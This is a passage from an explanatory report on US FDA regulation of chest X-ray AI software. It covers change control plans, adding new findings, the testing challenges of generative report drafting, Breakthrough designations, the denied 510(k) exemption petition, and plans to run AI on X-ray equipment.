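ChestView US has no predetermined change control plan (PCCP); the 510k Database entry *K241620* lists "PCCP Authorized: No". Gleamer therefore had no preauthorized way to retrain it without a new submission. If the September 2026 version is its successor, this would help explain why DeepHealth needed a new clearance even though the four categories had stayed the same.

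*FDA Clears Emerging AI-Powered CXR Software from Qure.ai* (Hall, 2026) reports that Qure.ai's qXR-Detect has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The company says the plan gives hospitals access to the latest version of the software. The planned changes probably include Qure.ai's possible switch from a convolutional network to a vision transformer.

This gives Qure.ai a practical advantage over a company without a plan, but it also means the published test results can go out of date sooner. A hospital that reads the FDA summary in two years could be using a version with a different encoder, so it should also ask Qure.ai for the test results from the latest update.

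No public record confirms whether the September 2026 version has a PCCP. Qure.ai publicized its plan, and DeepHealth would have had a similar reason to do so, particularly as it presents its model as a base for later functions. The lack of an announcement is therefore weak evidence that there isn't a plan. The FDA summary should show whether there is one when it appears.

### Adding rib fractures

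DeepHealth could probably find a predicate easily for a version that also marks rib fractures, because a predicate does not have to mark the same findings and qXR-Detect already covers bone.

The new version would still need its own 510(k), because tests on nodules, consolidation, the mediastinum and the pleural space don't show how well it detects problems in the ribs. A PCCP probably couldn't replace that submission. According to Carey, when the FDA rejected Harrison.ai's petition in April 2026, it reasoned that the expertise, data collection and reference standard suitable for one use may not suit another. For example, a panel that reliably recognizes fluid on an X-ray may miss a hairline fracture that a CT scan would show.

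A foundation model may reduce the number of labeled fractures needed to train a detector, but not the number needed to test it. DeepHealth might still need about 250 patients with fractures to measure sensitivity, whether it had trained the detector on 500 examples or 50,000. It would also have to test clinicians reading with the software. The company's promised speedup therefore applies to only part of the work.

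The company would also have to consider the product as a whole, because false boxes can add up even when each new detector is accurate in its own test. If errors were independent, adding a rib-fracture detector with 95% specificity to ChestView US would raise the share of X-rays without any of these findings that get a false box from about 15% to about 19%.

### Drafting a report

Report drafting is a much larger step. None of the regulations for detection, triage or diagnostic software mentions writing text, so a manufacturer would have to persuade the FDA that a suitable predicate exists. If none does, the manufacturer could request De Novo classification, a route for new types of device whose risks regulators can control without full premarket approval.

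Calling the product a writing aid wouldn't avoid FDA review. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* explains that US law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, but only if it does not analyze medical images. A program that analyzes an X-ray and writes "no pneumothorax" does not qualify, though one that only tidies up a radiologist's dictation might.

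DeepHealth already has clearance for one product that drafts reports. According to HLTH's *DeepHealth Secures FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Breast Ultrasound Automation* (2026), the software finds breast lesions, describes them in a standard vocabulary and drafts a structured report. That clearance shows that software that drafts reports can get through the 510(k) process. But it is a limited precedent for software that composes free text about a chest X-ray, because testers can check each field of a structured report against a limited set of answers.

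By December 2026, three developers had received Breakthrough Device designation for software that drafts reports of this broader kind. Aidoc had also received the designation for a chest X-ray triage product.

| Software | Designation announced | What it would do | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognita CXR | March 2026 | Assess a chest X-ray and draft the report | 18% more efficient reading; detection 16–65% better, depending on the finding |
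| Aidoc, First Read | June 2026 | Draft text on more than 100 chest X-ray findings | No performance figures |
| Aidoc, CARE Chest X-Ray Triage | September 2026 | Flag air in the mediastinum and collapse of a lung or lobe | No performance figures |
| Harrison.ai, draft reporting | Late November 2026 | Draft reports from current and earlier images, earlier reports and clinical history | 49% less reporting time; drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that radiologists missed |

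There is no sign that the FDA has since cleared any of the four. In September 2026, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any device with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In November, Harrison.ai still described its software as investigational.

That count depends on how generative AI is defined. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA had already cleared software from UpDoc that uses a language model to talk to patients between visits and can adjust their insulin doses within limits set by a physician. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) describes the conversation as built around a fixed protocol. The agency may therefore not count the device as generative AI. Chest X-ray reports have no comparable protocol to prevent the text generator from making the important decisions.

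### What the designations and early results show

The Breakthrough program is for devices that could improve the treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or seriously debilitating conditions. Harrison.ai reports that 16% of designated devices have received marketing authorization (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). That figure includes recently designated devices, which have had little time to obtain it. Harrison.ai has obtained clearance for two of its own four designated devices.

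A designation can also be narrower than the product. Healthcare Dive reports that First Read should cover more than 100 findings, but that Aidoc declined to list them. According to Aidoc (2026), the designation applies to only four life-threatening findings. The company acknowledges that generated reports have known risks, including errors, inconsistencies and overreliance on the software.

Aidoc's September breakthrough device designation is for software that prioritizes urgent examinations. Hall (2026), in *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software*, reports that it was the year's third for products built on Aidoc's CARE foundation model. But Aidoc's June announcement dates the first of the three to September 2025, so "third in about a year" would be more accurate.

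The results for Cognita CXR are preliminary internal data from its developer, as Hall notes. If "18% more efficient" means that radiologists read 118 X-rays in the time they used to need for 100, each X-ray took about 15% less time. The detection figures are harder to interpret without the starting values. For example, a rise in sensitivity from 20% to 33% is a relative improvement of 65%, but only 13 percentage points.

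Harrison.ai discloses a little more. In its pilot reader study, showing radiologists a draft report cut reporting time by 49% (95% interval, 43% to 54%). Some of that saving would come from typing less, but radiologists could also have looked less carefully at the image. Only their error rates would show whether they did. In the Munich study of detection software, several radiologists read faster without becoming more accurate.

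The 63% figure comes from an internal test of 14 important findings. For every ten abnormalities that radiologists missed, the drafts contained about six. That is promising, but a buyer also needs to know how many false findings the drafts contained, how many real findings they omitted that radiologists would have reported without the draft, and whether radiologists kept the correct additions.

### Why free text is harder to test than boxes

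A tester can usually evaluate detection software by counting right and wrong answers for each finding. A drafted report contains many statements, and each can be wrong in several ways. For example, the draft might put an effusion on the wrong side, describe a large effusion as small, or describe one as new when it was there last week.

Comparing a drafted report's wording with a radiologist's doesn't work well. "No pneumothorax" and "pneumothorax" differ by one word but mean the opposite, while "the lungs are clear" and "no focal airspace disease" share no words but could both acceptably describe the same image. Someone has to judge what each statement means and how much harm an error could do.

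Errors also accumulate across the statements in a report. If a report contains ten statements, each independently correct 98% of the time, about 18% of reports will contain at least one error. Most of these errors might be trivial, so testers would also have to distinguish minor errors, such as a misdescribed old scar, from serious ones, such as a missed collapsed lung.

Testing also becomes harder as the number of findings grows. To measure sensitivity for 100 findings with 250 positive cases each, a developer would need 25,000 positive examples. One X-ray can provide several, but some findings are so rare that even a large hospital might not have 250 cases. A fixed list like the one planned for First Read at least makes such a test possible. Software that can mention anything might also confidently report a disease that nobody thought to include in the test.

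Generative software may also describe the same X-ray differently from one run to the next. A tester can run every image several times, but must then decide whether the descriptions differ only in wording or give different diagnoses.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on these problems. It describes a way to test generative devices that is partly modeled on how physicians qualify. Developers would begin with large-scale tests away from patients, covering areas such as clinical knowledge, overconfidence, differences between patient groups and consistency over repeated runs. They would test the finished device, "and not the foundation model standing alone", as Innolitics quotes the paper. Good results for DeepHealth's encoder would therefore not be enough to support a report-writing product built on it.

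In the next stage, which would be closer to clinical use, the software could draft reports that the hospital stores but hides from its radiologists. Testers could then compare the drafts with reports that the software had not influenced, a condition that the Bern comparison of ChestView and Rayvolve could not guarantee. Because the radiologists would not see the drafts, a reader study or a trial would still be necessary to test whether they would notice mistakes in them.

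Where there is no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the output with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". The second standard would be easier to meet, but software could meet it while making the same mistakes as typical radiologists. A draft report that only matched the median radiologist's performance might add very little for cancers hidden behind ribs.

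### How much review should come before sale?

Harrison.ai believes the FDA reviews too much in advance. On October 22, 2025, the agency received the company's petition to exempt certain detection, diagnostic and triage software from 510(k) review, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The exemption would have let a company with at least one earlier clearance for software of this general kind release further products without a new 510(k). For triage software, the earlier clearance would have had to be for triage.

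Such companies would still have had to meet the existing special controls, and also to monitor performance after sale and sell only to sites that trained their users. Under these terms, DeepHealth could probably have added rib fracture detection to Chest XRay without asking the FDA.

The argument for the petition was that US rules are slow and encourage companies to offer fewer functions. Manufacturers often seek clearance for a few narrow tasks and leave out functions that they sell elsewhere, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. The FDA took 267 days to review ChestView US, compared with an average of 107 for radiology devices in the 510k Database, which supports the complaint about speed. But Carey reports that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025.

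The FDA rejected the petition on April 1, 2026, after receiving more than 45 comments, most opposed. It reasoned that one clearance does not show that a company can develop every later product well. It also objected that each company would judge the risks of its own device and design its own monitoring, with no way for the agency to evaluate the plan. The FDA suggested PCCPs and early discussions with its reviewers instead.

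The FDA has the stronger argument about new findings. Bhat and colleagues tested each finding separately and learned that merging datasets had badly weakened their detection of pneumothorax. An experienced company would probably run such tests too, but a review lets someone outside the company ask whether it did. The case for exemption is better for small updates to a product the FDA has already examined, and PCCPs are meant for those.

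Radiologists' societies also want more flexible rules, but with more oversight. RSNA (2026) opposed the petition and pointed out that AI can fail silently, by missing a finding or delaying a diagnosis. It also criticized keeping models unchanged after clearance while patients and imaging methods change. It proposes strengthening PCCPs and making them mandatory, publishing histories of software versions, and letting hospitals as well as companies report performance problems directly to the FDA.

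The American College of Radiology (2026) focused on conditions the FDA should impose if it granted the petition. Companies would have to publish summaries of their devices and join an independent national registry that compares performance across hospitals. Radiologists who wrote to the college worried that exemption would shift the work of checking software to hospitals. Hospitals receive no dedicated payment for this work, and small practices may not have the staff to do it.

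The college wrote that the FDA might consider accepting standalone tests in place of reader studies if only clinicians qualified to interpret images independently could use the software. This would weaken the evidence gathered before sale. The experiments on wrong advice are a good reason to keep reader studies, since even very experienced radiologists often accepted an AI's mistakes. The college's examples of qualified users are radiologists and other imaging specialists, so the restriction could also exclude emergency physicians, who gained the most in the study of ChestView US.

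Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA, in an August discussion paper, is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about generative AI before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. The amount of evidence needed would depend on how strongly the software directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the law firm Covington (2026). How much evidence report-drafting software would need is open to argument, because a radiologist must sign the draft and so makes the final decision, but a false "no pneumothorax" could be fatal.

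Companies could also give the FDA confidential information about a foundation model, such as the origin of its training data, for use in reviews of products built on it. Doing so would not authorize the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). This option could be useful if DeepHealth licensed a model from a supplier that did not want to reveal how it trained the model.

The FDA's paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not guidance and changes no rules. It gave October 19, 2026, as the deadline for comments.

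Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. The firm's clients would also benefit from cheaper routes to market. Elad Walach, Aidoc's chief executive, told MedTech Dive that specific guidance on generative AI would be helpful but not critical. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring. She considers current standards too loose and thinks vendors should ensure their products keep working, which in her experience doesn't always happen.

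Monitoring software after sale is better than testing it beforehand for discovering that it works badly with a particular hospital's machines. But monitoring is a poor substitute for earlier tests on rare, dangerous findings, because a single hospital gathers cases so slowly. A developer can collect several hundred cases before sale and test the software on them without exposing any patient to it. In its letter, RSNA describes the existing systems for monitoring medical AI after sale as underdeveloped, so relying on them now would be premature.

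### AI on the X-ray machine

On December 1, 2026, GE HealthCare and DeepHealth announced that they intend to explore running AI directly on X-ray equipment. Imaging Technology News' *GE HealthCare, DeepHealth Expand Relationship in X-ray Imaging* (2026) describes the goal as bringing information from AI closer to the moment when the image is taken. The companies have worked together since 2024, initially on breast cancer. Their plans include specific breast, thyroid and remote-scanning products, but for X-ray they mention only this exploration and don't name Chest XRay.

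A result shown on the X-ray machine within seconds could, in principle, reach staff while the patient is still in the room. This could address a weakness that LungIMPACT exposed, since a faster report may achieve little once the patient has gone home.

Moving a cloud-based detector such as ChestView US onto an X-ray machine would also raise new regulatory questions. The move could change the image the software receives or require a smaller model, and DeepHealth would have to assess whether either change could affect accuracy. If the machine alerted staff to an urgent case, it would be performing triage. If it showed boxes to the radiographer taking the X-ray, it would have a new kind of user who was not included in Gleamer's reader study.
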